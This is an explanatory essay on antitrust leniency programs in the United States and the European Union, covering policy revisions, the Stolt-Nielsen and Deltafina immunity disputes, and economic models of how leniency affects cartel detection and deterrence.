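Another Division policy, Amnesty Plus, led from one cartel case to another. A company negotiating a guilty plea over one cartel could report a second, unrelated one and receive immunity for the second and a further discount on its fine for the first. In 2002 about thirty grand juries were investigating suspected international cartels, and more than half of those investigations had begun with evidence from an investigation of a different industry.

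### Hammond's three conditions

Hammond drew three conditions for a successful program from this experience. Penalties must be severe, companies must fear detection, and an applicant must be able to predict how the authority will treat it.

He argued that without severe penalties, companies treat fines as a cost of doing business. His example was Roche, which had not been deterred by its fine in the citric acid case. He thought prison was the strongest deterrent, because some executives in the graphite electrodes cartel had personally made millions from it and a fine on their employer would not have affected them. Fear of detection matters because a company that expects never to be caught has nothing to gain from a pardon.

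Hammond was most emphatic about predictability. He called for "the abdication of prosecutorial discretion" and warned that "uncertainty in the qualification process will kill an amnesty program". His evidence was the failure of the 1978 version, which is a weak test on its own because fines were also low in those years. The two-firm example supports him better. Doubling the fine from 40 to 80 doubles the expected cost of silence from 4 to 8, but it also doubles the cost of a confession that the Division rejects. Heavier fines therefore make a guaranteed pardon more valuable, but the firm still has to be more than 90 percent sure of acceptance to prefer confessing.

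A higher risk of detection makes up for some uncertainty. If the chance of conviction is 30 percent instead of 10, the firm needs to be only 70 percent sure of leniency. An authority with a strong record of catching cartels can offer vaguer terms than one that depends on confessions to find them. This fits the 1993 design, which gives firms the most certainty before an investigation and leaves more to judgment afterwards.

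### From unwritten practice to the revision of 2022

The 1993 text has no marker system. Today a company first applies for a marker, then receives a conditional letter once it has supplied enough information. The final letter normally comes only after the investigation and any prosecutions end. The company therefore cooperates for years on a conditional promise, and the Department withdrew one such promise from the shipping company Stolt-Nielsen. For a long time the Division explained its practice mainly in speeches. According to the *Foreword* to a legal handbook that covers the program, the Division published frequently asked questions and model letters in 2008 and updated the questions in 2017, but did not change the policy itself until April 2022.

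The revision of 4 April 2022 requires a company to report a cartel promptly after discovering it. The old policy required the company only to end its own part promptly, so it could quietly leave the cartel, wait to see whether anyone else talked, and still seek immunity as long as no one had. Under the new rule, a company that waits can lose its chance of immunity.

An applicant must now also use its best efforts to repair the harm and improve its compliance program. Powers and Goldman (2023) note in *Remediation, Compliance, and Restitution Under the New Leniency Policy* that the duty to remedy harm applies before the conditional letter. Employees of a Type B applicant are no longer presumed to be protected. Under the current text, in the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, the Division alone judges whether its evidence would have convicted a Type B applicant, and it may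 count the company's criminal record against it. Companies that coerced others or led the cartel cannot qualify at all, though their role was once a factor to weigh under Type B.

Defense lawyers objected that the changes made immunity harder to get and to predict. Winston & Strawn's *Boosting Immunity* (2022) argued that the new duties narrowed eligibility when applications had apparently already fallen steeply since 2016. The policy does not define "promptly" in days, and the Division judges a company's remedial efforts case by case. Lawyers writing in Mondaq attributed the changes to a wish to match the Department's other self-reporting policies, which already required promptness and did not protect employees. Vinson & Elkins' *DOJ Antitrust Division's Updates to Long-Standing Leniency Program Trigger Concern* noted that the Division had not invited public comment first.

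Some lawyers complained about more than the text. Hellings (2023), in *Disconnect Between DOJ Antitrust Division Prosecutors and Criminal Antitrust Bar*, accused the Division of adding a duty to make secret recordings and, in at least two cases, of indicting people who had expected non-prosecution agreements in return for their cooperation.

The Department replied that the promptness rule was fair. Jonathan Kanter, then head of the Division, said, as quoted on JD Supra, that a company that "sits on its hands hoping it goes unnoticed does not deserve leniency". Officials also said the revision made the policy clearer. DOJ's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy and Issues Revised Plain Language Answers* (2022) announced nearly fifty new questions and answers, and Price and Burnham (2022), in *Antitrust Division Updates Enhancing Accessibility*, explained that the Division had moved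 the policy into the prosecutors' manual partly to show that the changes would last. Asked about the reported fall in applications, a Division official said that "the numbers are holding steady" but gave no figures.

The critics represent companies that want immunity, so they have an interest in easier terms. But they also advise those companies on whether to apply, so by Hammond's reasoning their doubts can reduce applications even if the Division never turns a deserving company away. The promptness rule probably gives a company that discovers a cartel today a stronger reason to hurry, but a company whose lawyers found one two years ago and kept quiet may conclude that it no longer qualifies and never come forward.

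According to DOJ's current *Leniency Policy* web page, the Antitrust Division judges each application by the version of the policy in force when the applicant received its marker. The Division reissued its questions and answers in January 2023 and has edited the policy text since. Under the current text, a buyer that finds a cartel inside a company it is acquiring can expect to avoid charges if the parties meet the leniency conditions, disclose the cartel before the deal closes and agree to delay the merger timetable.

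### Applying before the facts are in

In 2026 officials began telling companies to report even sooner. Daniel Glad, acting head of the Division's criminal enforcement, warned in his speech *Old Crime, New Code* that taking several weeks to decide whether to report had become dangerous. Since July 2025 the Department has offered cash rewards to individuals who report antitrust crimes, so a company now has to worry about its own staff as well as its rivals. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), Glad urged companies in September to seek a marker at the first sign of wrongdoing, before completing an internal investigation.

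The conditions of the 1993 policy explain much of the urgency to confess. An employee's tip counts as information from another source, so it rules out Type A leniency for the company. The company may still qualify under Type B, but it must then pass the fairness test, and since 2022 its executives can't count on protection.

Applying early is risky because a company may have to identify itself to prosecutors before its lawyers know how far the conduct went or whether the company led it. If the lawyers later find that it was the ringleader, it does not qualify for immunity.

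## What did the European Union change in 2002?

In February 2002 the European Commission promised full immunity from fines to the first cartel member to report, and it began confirming that promise in writing within weeks of an application. Its 1996 program had offered the first reporter a large reduction in its fine but set the amount only when the case ended, years later. The new terms brought the EU close to the American policy of 1993, except that the Commission continued to reward companies that confessed after the first.

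### The offer of 1996

The European Commission's *Commission Notice on the non-imposition or reduction of fines in cartel cases* (1996) set three levels of fine reduction. A company that reported a cartel before the Commission had ordered an investigation could expect a cut of at least 75 percent, and perhaps no fine at all. If the Commission had already inspected the members' offices but not found enough evidence to bring a case, the cut was 50 to 75 percent. Any other company that cooperated could get 10 to 50 percent, sometimes just for not contesting the Commission's account of the facts.

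A company could not easily tell whether it met the conditions for the two higher levels. It had to be the first to supply "decisive evidence" of the cartel, a phrase the Notice did not define. It also must not have compelled another firm to join, instigated the cartel or "played a determining role" in it. A large producer that had attended every meeting for ten years could hardly be sure how officials would describe its role. A company also could not know how much the Commission had already found out, and the highest discount was not available if the Commission could already establish the cartel.

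The Commission decided all these points, and the size of the discount, only in its final decision on the cartel. Investigations typically took at least three or four years, according to Stephan's *An Empirical Assessment of the European Leniency Notice*. The brewer Interbrew revealed a Belgian beer cartel to the Commission, which then found that Interbrew had played a determining role and cut its fine by only 50 percent. Ajinomoto revealed the lysine cartel but also got only a 50 percent cut, because it had held back documents.

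In the two-firm example, the full fine is 40 and staying silent before an investigation has an expected cost of 4. A firm that is sure of the top level of discount, but has no idea where between 75 and 100 percent its discount will fall, expects to pay 5 on average, so it does better to stay silent. Even a firm that is otherwise confident of paying nothing does better to stay silent if it sees more than a one in five chance of paying half the fine, or 20, as Interbrew did.

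### Immunity for the first to report

Ratliff (2003) describes two routes to immunity under the 2002 Notice. A company could be the first to supply enough evidence for the Commission to order a surprise inspection. If no company had earned immunity that way, the first to supply enough evidence to prove the infringement could receive it. This second route stayed open after an inspection, when the 1996 Notice had offered a fine reduction of at most 75 percent.

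The first route made the greater difference because applicants no longer had to prove the cartel. The Commission could instead use its own powers to search the other members' offices. Officials particularly wanted the names, positions and office locations of the people involved at the other companies, which applicants sometimes forgot to include.

Bertus van Barlingen reviewed the program's first year in the European Commission's *Competition Policy Newsletter* (2003). Almost every new application for immunity had led within a few weeks to a formal decision granting it, on condition that the company kept cooperating. Only companies that had coerced others were now excluded from immunity. Van Barlingen explained that exposing and ending a cartel was worth more to society than punishing every active member, even a ringleader.

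A hesitant company could also apply in two steps. It first gave the Commission a detailed list of its evidence, but not the evidence itself. An entry might describe, for example, the report of a meeting on a certain date at which named members discussed prices. If the Commission decided that such evidence would be enough, the company handed over the documents and received conditional immunity.

The applicant had to leave the cartel without alerting its partners before the inspections. It could not attend meetings or ask for information, but it could still take the other members' calls about planned price increases as long as it did not act on them. The program had no official marker to hold a company's place in line while it gathered evidence. A company in a hurry could file what it had and add to it for a week or two, but only until a second company submitted evidence.

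The 2006 Notice, which still applies, closed several of these gaps.

| | 1996 Notice | 2002 Notice | 2006 Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to report, before an inspection | 75 to 100 percent off | Immunity | Immunity |
| First to report, after an inspection | 50 to 75 percent off | Immunity, if the Commission cannot yet prove the case and no one else has it | Same |
| Evidence required | "Decisive" | Enough for an inspection, or to prove the infringement | Same, with guidance on what to supply |
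| Barred from the top reward | Coercers, instigators and firms with a determining role | Coercers | Coercers |
| When the first reporter learns where it stands | Final decision | Soon after applying, in writing | Same |
| Holding a place in the queue | No provision | A week or two, informally | Marker |
| Later applicants | 10 to 50 percent off | 30 to 50, then 20 to 30, then up to 20 percent off | Same |

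### Who applied, and why

In the first year of the 2002 Notice, the Commission received more than twenty applications for immunity, each about a different cartel. In the six years of the 1996 Notice, companies had asked for leniency of any kind in only sixteen cases, and the Commission had granted full immunity in three. Most of the earlier applicants had come forward after an inspection to get a smaller fine, while most of the new ones applied before the Commission had taken any action. In total, the Commission received 80 applications under the 1996 Notice and 167 under the 2002 Notice by the end of 2005, though several could concern the same cartel.

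The new terms probably caused much of this increase, but fines were rising too, as they had in the United States in the 1990s. Fines over the previous five years came to almost €4 billion, more than €3 billion of it from the last two, according to an article by François Arbault in the same issue of the European Commission's newsletter. The first year's count also included a backlog of older cartels, because some companies searched their own files and reported every cartel they found. One case could also lead to another, as when Degussa, a chemical maker the Commission was investigating over two cartels, reported two more, in acrylic glass and hydrogen peroxide, and received immunity for both.

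Neelie Kroes, then the competition commissioner, said in April 2005 that the 2002 Notice had created a serious workload problem for the Commission, according to Arnold & Porter's *International leniency regimes* (2005). The firm's *Cartel prosecution in the US and the EU* (2007) reports that the Commission chose not to investigate further in a number of cases in which it had refused an applicant conditional immunity.

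The 1996 Notice had uncovered less on its own than the Commission claimed. Stephan, a competition lawyer at the University of East Anglia, examined the Commission's cartel decisions up to April 2007 and found 23 cases that began with applications under that Notice. His count is higher than sixteen because the Commission decided ten of the 23 after 2002. In 15 of the 23, the U.S. Justice Department had pursued the same cartel, or a closely related one, earlier or at about the same time. Those 15 cases accounted for 63 percent of the fines. A company that had already confessed in Washington, or expected to, had much less to lose by confessing in Brussels.

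According to Stephan, seven of the other eight cartels had already failed when a member reported them. The exception was a cartel in copper plumbing tubes, which Mueller reported in 2001 while it was still running. Mueller had joined only in 1997, nine years after the cartel began. Eleven of the 23 cases concerned chemicals, and in all eleven the companies applied for leniency after the cartel had ended, although three of the separate vitamin agreements were still in force. New Chinese producers had undercut several of the chemical cartels, and others ended once investigators were looking into vitamins.

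Stephan's division between American and European successes is rough. Because the American program is confidential, he had to date its cases largely by the first fine the Justice Department announced. In parallel cases, a company may have weighed both offers before it confessed to either authority. He credits those cases to the United States because its penalties were heavier and included prison. That is a reasonable guess about the companies' motives, but the decisions are not enough to confirm it.

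He also looked at the first eight cases that began with applications under the 2002 Notice. Only three had an American counterpart, which fits the view that the new terms alone drew companies in. But four of the eight were again in chemicals and involved companies already caught up in earlier cases, and eight cases are too few to establish a trend.

### Markers and national authorities

The European Commission routinely grants the markers it introduced in 2006, usually for one month, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on Leniency* (2022). The Commission may also authorize an applicant to stay in the cartel to a limited extent until the inspections, because a member that suddenly skips a planned meeting could make the others suspicious.

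The guidance also deals with a problem the Commission had met in 2003. A company that could find out anonymously whether immunity was still available would learn whether any of its partners had confessed, and if none had, it could go back to the cartel reassured. At the time, the Commission made callers name at least the industry, such as construction or chemicals. A lawyer can now discuss whether some conduct would count as a secret cartel without naming even the industry. To learn whether immunity is still available, however, the lawyer must name the product and promise that the client will apply at once if it is.

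The Commission says it has never found an immunity applicant ineligible because it had coerced others, and that it has withdrawn conditional immunity only once, from Deltafina in an Italian tobacco case. Its final decisions are public and describe how it treated each applicant, so outsiders can check more of the European record than of the American one.

An application to the Commission does not count as an application to the competition authorities of the member states, which may take over all or part of a case. A company therefore has to protect its place in line at several authorities. Papanikolaou (2019), in *Leniency Will Remain an Essential Part of the EU's Cartel Enforcement Toolkit*, a Commission official's account of the rules, gives the example of the logistics company DHL. DHL was first in line at the Commission for a freight forwarding cartel, but its short application in Italy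 did not mention road freight. Another cartel member applied to the Italian authority for road freight before DHL corrected the omission, and received the immunity there.

The EU addressed this problem in the ECN+ Directive, a law on national competition authorities. ECN stands for the European Competition Network, which consists of those authorities and the Commission. The directive, published in January 2019, gave member states two years to carry it out. Every state must have a program that offers immunity and reduced fines for secret cartels. If a cartel affects more than three states, national authorities must accept a short summary application from a company that has applied to the Commission. An authority that takes up the case then asks for a full application and treats it as filed on the date of the summary. A company can still make DHL's mistake, because it remains responsible for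 describing the cartel correctly.

The directive also protects the people a company needs as witnesses. Member states that punish individuals for cartels must protect current and former staff of immunity applicants from those penalties under competition law if they cooperate. Three years later the Justice Department moved in the opposite direction and stopped presuming that Type B leniency covered employees.

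### One winner or ranked reductions

The difference between the single American pardon and the EU's scale of discounts is smaller in practice. Stephan notes that later companies in the United States can negotiate a lower fine for cooperating when they plead guilty. But a European company can predict its discount fairly closely instead of having to bargain for it. In decisions under the current fining rules up to September 2022, 74 percent of companies in the first band received a cut of 40 to 50 percent. Under the 2006 Notice, there were only three cases in which applicants failed to provide evidence valuable enough to qualify.

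Since 2006, these discounts have saved companies about €6 billion in fines, and immunity has saved the first companies to report another €10 billion. The Commission imposed €15 billion in fines over the same period.

The argument for granting leniency only to the first firm to confess is that a discount for the second makes it safer to wait. In the earlier example of two firms under investigation whose cartel might survive, each gains 2 if both keep quiet and gets 0 if it reports alone. If a firm can also wait and confess second, it would pay 40 without a discount, so it should wait only if it puts the chance of its partner confessing below about 5 percent. With a 50 percent discount, it would pay 20 and could wait at any risk up to about 9 percent. This adds to Harrington's objection that such discounts make collusion cheaper.

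The argument for ranked discounts is that one confession may not be enough to convict the other members of a cartel. The Commission's guidance says that a company's own statement generally needs corroboration from documents of the time or from another applicant. Suppose a cartel has three members. The first has immunity, and its evidence alone gives a 60 percent chance of convicting the other two, who would each be fined 40. If they get no discount and fight the case, each expects to pay 24, or 48 in total. Now suppose the next firm to confess gets half off. That firm would rather pay a certain 20 than an expected 24, and if its evidence makes the case against the third firm certain, the third pays 40. The total rises to 60 despite the discount.

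If the first confession had a 90 percent chance of convicting the others, the same discount would lower the total from 72 to 60. The discount would lower the total whenever that chance was above 75 percent, and raise it between 50 and 75 percent. Below 50 percent, neither remaining firm would accept half off, because it would expect to pay less by fighting.

The EU's rules partly reflect this reasoning. A later company gets its place in the ranking only when its evidence meets the test of significant added value, so the second company to apply can fall behind the third if it brings too little. But nearly every company that cooperates passes the test, so the Commission may be reducing fines in exchange for some confessions it doesn't need.

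Another rule, partial immunity, protects companies whose evidence shows that the cartel was worse than the Commission could otherwise prove. Suppose the Commission can prove five years of price fixing, and a later applicant has notes showing that it went on for ten. If the extra years doubled the applicant's fine, a 50 percent discount would only bring it back to the fine it faced before it came forward. The Commission therefore disregards the extra years when it fines the first company to provide compelling evidence of them, but it can count them against the others.

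## Can a company rely on the promise of immunity?

A company that applies for immunity hands over its evidence long before it knows whether it will escape punishment, and until then it has only a conditional promise. If the authority withdraws that promise, the company is worse off than if it had kept quiet, because officials now have its documents and its employees' statements.

The authority may be tempted to break its promise of immunity, since the evidence that convicts the other cartel members would usually convict the applicant too. But it also needs to be able to withdraw immunity, or an applicant could confess to half of what it did and go on colluding. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a withdrawal is justified. The Antitrust Division of the U.S. Justice Department and the European Commission have each reported one withdrawal. The company in the U.S. case kept its immunity after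 a long court fight, and the company in the European case lost it.

### The Stolt-Nielsen agreement

Stolt-Nielsen ships chemicals, edible oils and other liquids in parcel tankers, which have separate compartments for different customers' cargoes. In 1998 it began dividing customers with two rivals, Odfjell of Norway and Jo Tankers of the Netherlands. In early 2002 its general counsel, Paul O'Brien, found a memo left anonymously on his desk. Its author weighed the pros and cons of competing with Odfjell and concluded that "continued coop is preferable". O'Brien took his concerns to the chairman of the tanker business, Samuel Cooperman, and resigned in March.

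The company responded with a new antitrust policy. Judge Kauffman (2007) later found in *United States of America v. Stolt-Nielsen S.A* that it had held compulsory seminars around the world, made employees sign a promise to comply and given its new rulebook to competitors as well as staff. But it did not report the cartel. In November 2002 a newspaper article about a lawsuit by O'Brien led the Division to open an investigation, and Stolt-Nielsen asked about leniency only after that. The company's lawyer, John Nannes, had been a senior official at the Division.

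Nannes described the cartel to prosecutors on 8 January 2003, and a week later the two sides signed a conditional leniency agreement. The Division promised not to prosecute the company for anything it had done in connection with the cartel before the date of the letter. The company stated that it had taken "prompt and effective action" to end its part in the cartel when it discovered the conduct, and it promised full cooperation. The agreement gave no date for the discovery or for the end of the company's part. If the Division decided that the company had broken the agreement, it could prosecute and use everything the company had handed over.

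Stolt-Nielsen supplied about 25,000 pages of documents. The most damaging was a list of the customers each firm was to keep, which came from Richard Wingfield, the head of its tanker trading business. On 8 April 2003, less than three months after signing the agreement, the Division suspended it, saying it had evidence that the company had kept colluding after March 2002. In June it charged Wingfield, and in March 2004 it formally withdrew the company's leniency and announced that it would indict both the company and Wingfield. Meanwhile, it used Stolt-Nielsen's evidence to obtain guilty pleas from Odfjell and Jo Tankers. The two firms paid a combined $62 million, and three of their executives went to prison.

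### Three rulings on one promise

Stolt-Nielsen and Wingfield sued before the Division could indict them. Savage (2005), in *Stolt-Nielsen S.A. v. United States*, ruled for them on both timing and substance. He held that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, did not allow the government to cancel an immunity agreement on its own. A court had to find that the company had broken the agreement before any indictment, because a later ruling could not undo the damage of a wrongful indictment.

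Savage then found that the company had not broken the agreement. The Division claimed both sides had understood that the collusion had to stop by March 2002, but the letter contained no such deadline. James Griffin, the official who negotiated it, conceded that Nannes had never said the company's part ended that month. Griffin had also written a discovery date into an agreement with another company, so he could have done the same here. Savage barred the Division from indicting either the company or Wingfield.

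An appeals court reversed this in March 2006. Ambro (2006), in *Stolt-Nielsen, S.A. v. United States of America*, explained that the Constitution leaves the decision to prosecute to the executive. Courts can block an indictment only in narrow circumstances, chiefly when the threat of prosecution would deter people from speaking freely. A promise "not to prosecute" therefore protects a company from conviction but not from indictment. Stolt-Nielsen could use the agreement as a defense once the Division had indicted it, normally at a pretrial hearing. Ambro agreed that settling the matter earlier would often be a good idea but held that the law did not require it. He did not decide whether the company had broken the agreement.

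The Division obtained its indictment in September 2006, adding Cooperman as a defendant, and Kauffman dismissed it on 29 November 2007. He put the burden of proving a breach on the Division. He agreed with the Division that the company had discovered the conduct in early 2002, but he read "prompt and effective action" as a duty to make a prompt and diligent effort, which did not require every employee to stop at once. Because the Division had written the agreement, he resolved its ambiguities in the company's favor.

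Kauffman also found no credible evidence that Stolt-Nielsen had colluded after March 2002. The company had competed for contracts that the cartel had reserved for its rivals, and Odfjell executives had phoned Wingfield repeatedly to demand that he withdraw one bid. Odfjell and Jo Tankers pleaded guilty to charges covering a conspiracy that lasted until November 2002, but this need not contradict Kauffman's finding, since the two firms could have kept colluding without Stolt-Nielsen.

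Most of the Division's witnesses came from the companies that Stolt-Nielsen had reported. When the Division suspended the agreement, it had interviewed only one of them, Hugo Finlay of Jo Tankers, who received immunity for himself. Finlay's boss testified that he would "say whatever he needed to get his own release, his own immunity". A Stolt-Nielsen manager, Bjorn Jansen, first told prosecutors that the collusion had stopped in March 2002, but changed his account after the Division threatened to revoke his personal immunity. An authority that gives leniency in exchange for testimony therefore has to be careful with accusations against the first reporter, because the other cartel members also want leniency and may want revenge.

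The Division did not appeal. In *Justice Department Will Not Appeal Stolt-Nielsen Decision* (2007), the U.S. Department of Justice said that it was disappointed but respected the court's findings of fact. The company regained its immunity more than four and a half years after the suspension. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney said in *To Cooperate or Not* (2008) that the affair raised questions about the program's value and requirements.

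The two-firm example helps show how much protection the courts gave. Suppose fighting an indictment and winning costs a firm 10, a quarter of the full fine. Silence has an expected cost of 4, so a firm that is sure of winning should confess if it puts the chance of a wrongful withdrawal of immunity below 40 percent. Without the courts, it would be in the same position as an applicant under the 1978 program, and the chance would have to be below 10 percent. Savage's rule would have been even better for applicants, since a hearing before indictment would probably cost them less. Executives are less protected, because an arrest can end a career even if the case later collapses.

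### How Deltafina lost its immunity

Deltafina, an Italian tobacco processor, applied to the European Commission for immunity on 19 February 2002, the month the new Leniency Notice came out. The Commission had inspected tobacco companies in Spain the previous October, and the Italian processors' trade association knew about it. On 6 March the Commission granted Deltafina conditional immunity for a cartel among processors in Italy. On 14 March they discussed how to keep the application secret until the Commission could inspect the other cartel members, which it planned to do between 18 and 20 April.

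Deltafina's cooperation with the Commission stayed secret for less than three weeks after that meeting. Sharpston (2014), an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, gives the dates in an opinion on *Deltafina SpA v European Commission*. On 2 April a lawyer for Deltafina's American parent, Universal, told lawyers for two rivals' parent companies about the cooperation. On 4 April Deltafina's chairman told a meeting of the trade association, and both rivals applied for leniency that afternoon.

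Deltafina never told the Commission what its chairman had done. The Commission took up the matter only after a hearing in June 2004, where a representative of one of those rivals, Dimon Italia, pointed to two documents that summarized the chairman's statement. In October 2005 the Commission refused Deltafina final immunity and fined it €30 million, jointly with Universal, after a 50 percent reduction for its cooperation. By Deltafina's account, Dimon Italia received the same percentage reduction.

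The Commission accepted that Deltafina would have found it hard to hide its application, but objected that the chairman had disclosed it voluntarily, knowing that inspections were coming. Deltafina replied that the ground rules set at the meeting of 14 March allowed for disclosure. The General Court of the European Union rejected the challenge because a company that keeps such a disclosure from the Commission does not show "a genuine spirit of cooperation" (*The Court confirms the Commission's decision imposing a fine of €30 million*, 2011). It added that conditional immunity gave Deltafina no legitimate expectation of final immunity, because the Commission could not guarantee it before its final decision.

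The Court of Justice upheld the ruling in June 2014, more than twelve years after the application. According to a law firm's report on Mondaq, the court held that a voluntary disclosure broke the duty to cooperate unless the Commission had expressly and unequivocally authorized it in advance. Deltafina had also complained that the General Court took over five years to decide. Jones Day's *European Court of Justice Upholds European Commission's First Withdrawal of Immunity* (2014) reports that the delay did not reduce the fine, though the company could sue separately for damages.

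In the American case, Kauffman resolved uncertainty about the terms against the authority, which had written the agreement. The European courts left the risk with the applicant, which had to get clear permission for anything that might harm the investigation. Deltafina also had a weaker case on the facts than Stolt-Nielsen. Its chairman disclosed the application after the company had accepted the duty to cooperate, and the disclosure could have ruined the inspections. The Division accused Stolt-Nielsen of misconduct that came before the agreement, and it already had the evidence it had bargained for when it made the accusation.

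### Leaving a cartel without giving the game away

An applicant's duty to leave the cartel can conflict with its duty to keep the application secret, because a sudden exit makes the other members suspicious. Stolt-Nielsen sent its rivals its new antitrust rules in March 2002, which was an open way to leave. It had not yet applied for leniency, so it had no application to keep secret. A company that did this between its application and the inspections could give its partners time to destroy evidence.

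A 2026 commentary on Turkish law, published on Mondaq, describes the same conflict inside the company. Turkey's leniency regulation requires an applicant to stop taking part in the cartel unless officials tell it otherwise, but the applicant can tell only a few senior managers about the application. The sales staff who talk to competitors may hear that they must stop without learning that a single call could lose the company its immunity. The article gives a hypothetical example in which the Turkish authority revokes immunity because some of them carried on, but cites no actual case.

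The article argues that the duty to leave should start only after the authority has raided the other members. This would protect the evidence, but it would also let an applicant keep profiting from the cartel while the authority prepared the raids. The European Commission's practice of authorizing limited participation until the inspections costs buyers less and gives the company permission it can cite later. The Turkish regulation already leaves room for similar instructions. An applicant there would be wise to ask for them in writing and to report any employee who breaks the rules, since Deltafina's silence counted against it.

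### What makes the promise credible

Published terms let a company's lawyers work out in advance what could make it lose its immunity. In *A Matter of Trust*, a 2020 speech, Powers, a senior Division official, listed the written policy, the published answers to common questions and the model letters, and said there were "no unwritten rules". These documents are useful only if they define the terms that matter. Stolt-Nielsen signed the Division's standard letter, changed only in which companies and former employees it covered. In a 1998 policy statement, the Division had defined "discovery" as the date when the board or the company's lawyers first learned of the conduct, but the letter contained neither that definition nor a date.

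The 1993 policy had also removed much of the prosecutors' discretion over whom to admit. The agreement gave some of it back after the company had confessed, because the Division itself would decide whether the company had complied. Hammond had urged authorities in 2000 to give up such discretion, but in 2006 he was listed among the government lawyers in the Stolt-Nielsen appeal, defending the Division's freedom to indict a company it had promised not to prosecute.

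The Division is less likely to withdraw immunity later if it checks more before signing. It signed with Stolt-Nielsen a week after Nannes's presentation and never asked to interview Wingfield. Powers said that by 2020 applicants waited longer for a conditional letter than they had twenty years earlier, because staff now almost always wanted to interview several witnesses first. The disadvantage is that a company now reveals more while it holds only a marker.

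Authorities also need future applicants. Suppose an authority receives one confession a year, each of which lets it fine the other firm 40. If it breaks its word, it can fine both firms and collect 80, but no one ever confesses again. Keeping its word is worth 40/(1 − δ), so an authority that cared only about fines would keep it if its δ were at least 0.5. The two firms' cartel held together under the same condition before any authority threatened it, because both arrangements depend on giving up a quick gain to keep later ones. Officials who expect to leave their jobs soon may be less patient.

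The Division's own figures suggest that it had far more to lose than to gain by withdrawing Stolt-Nielsen's immunity. By 2007 it credited leniency applicants with nearly $4 billion in criminal fines since 1993, while the Stolt-Nielsen case had brought in $62 million. The Division said it had to protect the program's integrity by holding applicants to its requirements. That concern extends to future applicants, who would have little reason to stop colluding if a company could keep its immunity without stopping.

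In 2007 the Department said that Stolt-Nielsen was the only company it had tried to remove since the program began in 1978, and Powers said in 2020 that it was still the only applicant whose conditional leniency the Division had revoked. If a hundred companies had received conditional letters, one revocation would be a risk of 1 percent, far below the 10 percent that would make silence the better choice in the two-firm example. But the average matters less to a company whose own position is unclear. For example, a company that can't be sure when its last salesman stopped calling competitors may put its own risk well above 10 percent.

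The count also leaves out companies that the Division turned away before giving them a letter, and employees whom a letter does not cover. Powers explained that if prosecutors doubt an employee will cooperate, they can sign with the company and exclude that person. The employee must then try to earn a separate agreement, even though the company's letter may rest partly on what its staff have already told the lawyers.

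## Have leniency programs uncovered and prevented more cartels?

Leniency programs have brought authorities many cases. It is harder to show that they have reduced the number of cartels, because no one can count the cartels that stay hidden. Economists infer the number from the cartels that authorities catch, or from the profits and mergers of firms that may have colluded. The results are fairly favorable for the American reform of 1993. The European program of 1996 seems to have helped officials with their cases, but there is little sign that it deterred cartels.

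### Why a count of cases can mislead

Suppose 20 new cartels form in a country every year. Each year the authority discovers a tenth of existing cartels, and another tenth collapse undetected. The number of cartels settles at 100, and the authority discovers 10 a year.

The authority then starts a leniency program, and some years later it finds only 7 cartels a year. The program may have worked. If it doubled the chance of discovery and halved the number of new cartels, only 33 cartels would remain, and the authority would find about 7 of them each year. But it would also find about 7 a year if the chance of discovery had halved because officials were too busy with applicants to look for other cartels. The number of cartels would then have grown to 133.

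| What changes | Discoveries in the first year | Discoveries a year in the long run | Cartels in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| The chance of discovery doubles | 20 | 13 | 67 |
| The chance of discovery doubles and half as many cartels form | 20 | 7 | 33 |
| The chance of discovery halves | 5 | 7 | 133 |
| A third more cartels form | 10 | 13 | 133 |

An increase in the number of cartels found is just as hard to interpret. An authority that finds 13 cartels a year instead of 10 may have reduced the number of cartels by a third, or there may be a third more of them. *Modeling the Birth and Death of Cartels* (Harrington and Chang, 2009) points out that a highly successful policy should eventually produce no convictions, because few cartels would form. A policy that fails to detect existing cartels would also produce no convictions.

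When a leniency program starts, all existing cartels were formed under the old rules, so a sudden jump in discoveries in the first year suggests that the authority has become better at finding them. The later fall in discoveries is harder to interpret because its size depends partly on how many new cartels form.

### The American cases around 1993

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, used this kind of reasoning to test the American reform. In his model, industries move in and out of cartels at random, at rates he assumes instead of deriving from the firms' choices. A program that improves detection raises the number of discoveries at first. If it also discourages new cartels, discoveries then decline because there are fewer cartels to find.

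Miller compared these predictions with all the criminal charges that the Justice Department brought against cartels between 1985 and 2005. These were either grand jury indictments or informations, which prosecutors file themselves, usually when a defendant has agreed to plead guilty. According to *The EU Leniency Programme and Recidivism* (2014), he found that discoveries rose around the time of the new program and later fell back to their earlier level. Miller concluded that his tests were consistent with better detection and deterrence.

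If discoveries rise after a leniency program begins and then return to their old level, that can mean there are fewer cartels, because the number of cartels equals yearly discoveries divided by the chance of discovery. Suppose there are 100 cartels and authorities discover 10 a year. If discoveries jump to 20 in the program's first year, the chance of discovery has doubled to one in five. If discoveries later return to 10 and the chance stays at one in five, there must be only 50 cartels left.

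That calculation fails if the better detection was temporary. If American companies reported a backlog of old cartels after 1993, as some European companies did after 2002, discoveries would have jumped and then fallen back to normal. The number of cartels and the chance of finding one could both have returned to their earlier levels.

Even a lasting improvement in detection does not necessarily mean that fewer cartels form. If every cartel were eventually discovered, the number of discoveries would come to match the number of new cartels, so a return to the old level of discoveries would mean that as many cartels were forming as before. Fewer cartels would exist at any one time, but only because each was caught sooner. Miller's conclusion about deterrence therefore depends on how cartels end when no authority is involved, which is also hidden.

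Miller also studied only one reform in one country. Harrington and Chang note that a 1991 revision of the federal sentencing guidelines had already allowed much higher fines, which could have deterred cartels without any change in leniency. The first charges after August 1993 probably had little to do with the new leniency terms, because prosecutors need time to build a case and Hammond dated the surge in applications to the second half of the 1990s.

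### How long the discovered cartels had lasted

Harrington and Chang looked for a sign of deterrence that does not depend on the number of cases. In their model, each industry's profits vary at random from one period to the next. In a very profitable period, a firm gains more by undercutting its partners but would lose no more in future profits, so the cartel may collapse. Cartels break up sooner in industries where the gain from cheating is bigger. An industry whose cartel collapses or is convicted may later get a chance to form another.

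If heavier fines deter cartels without changing the chance of discovery, discoveries fall in proportion to the number of cartels, so the number of cases is a good guide to how many cartels exist. It is no longer a good guide when the chance of discovery also changes. Raising a very low chance produces more discoveries, but if the chance was already high, the number of cartels can fall enough that discoveries fall too.

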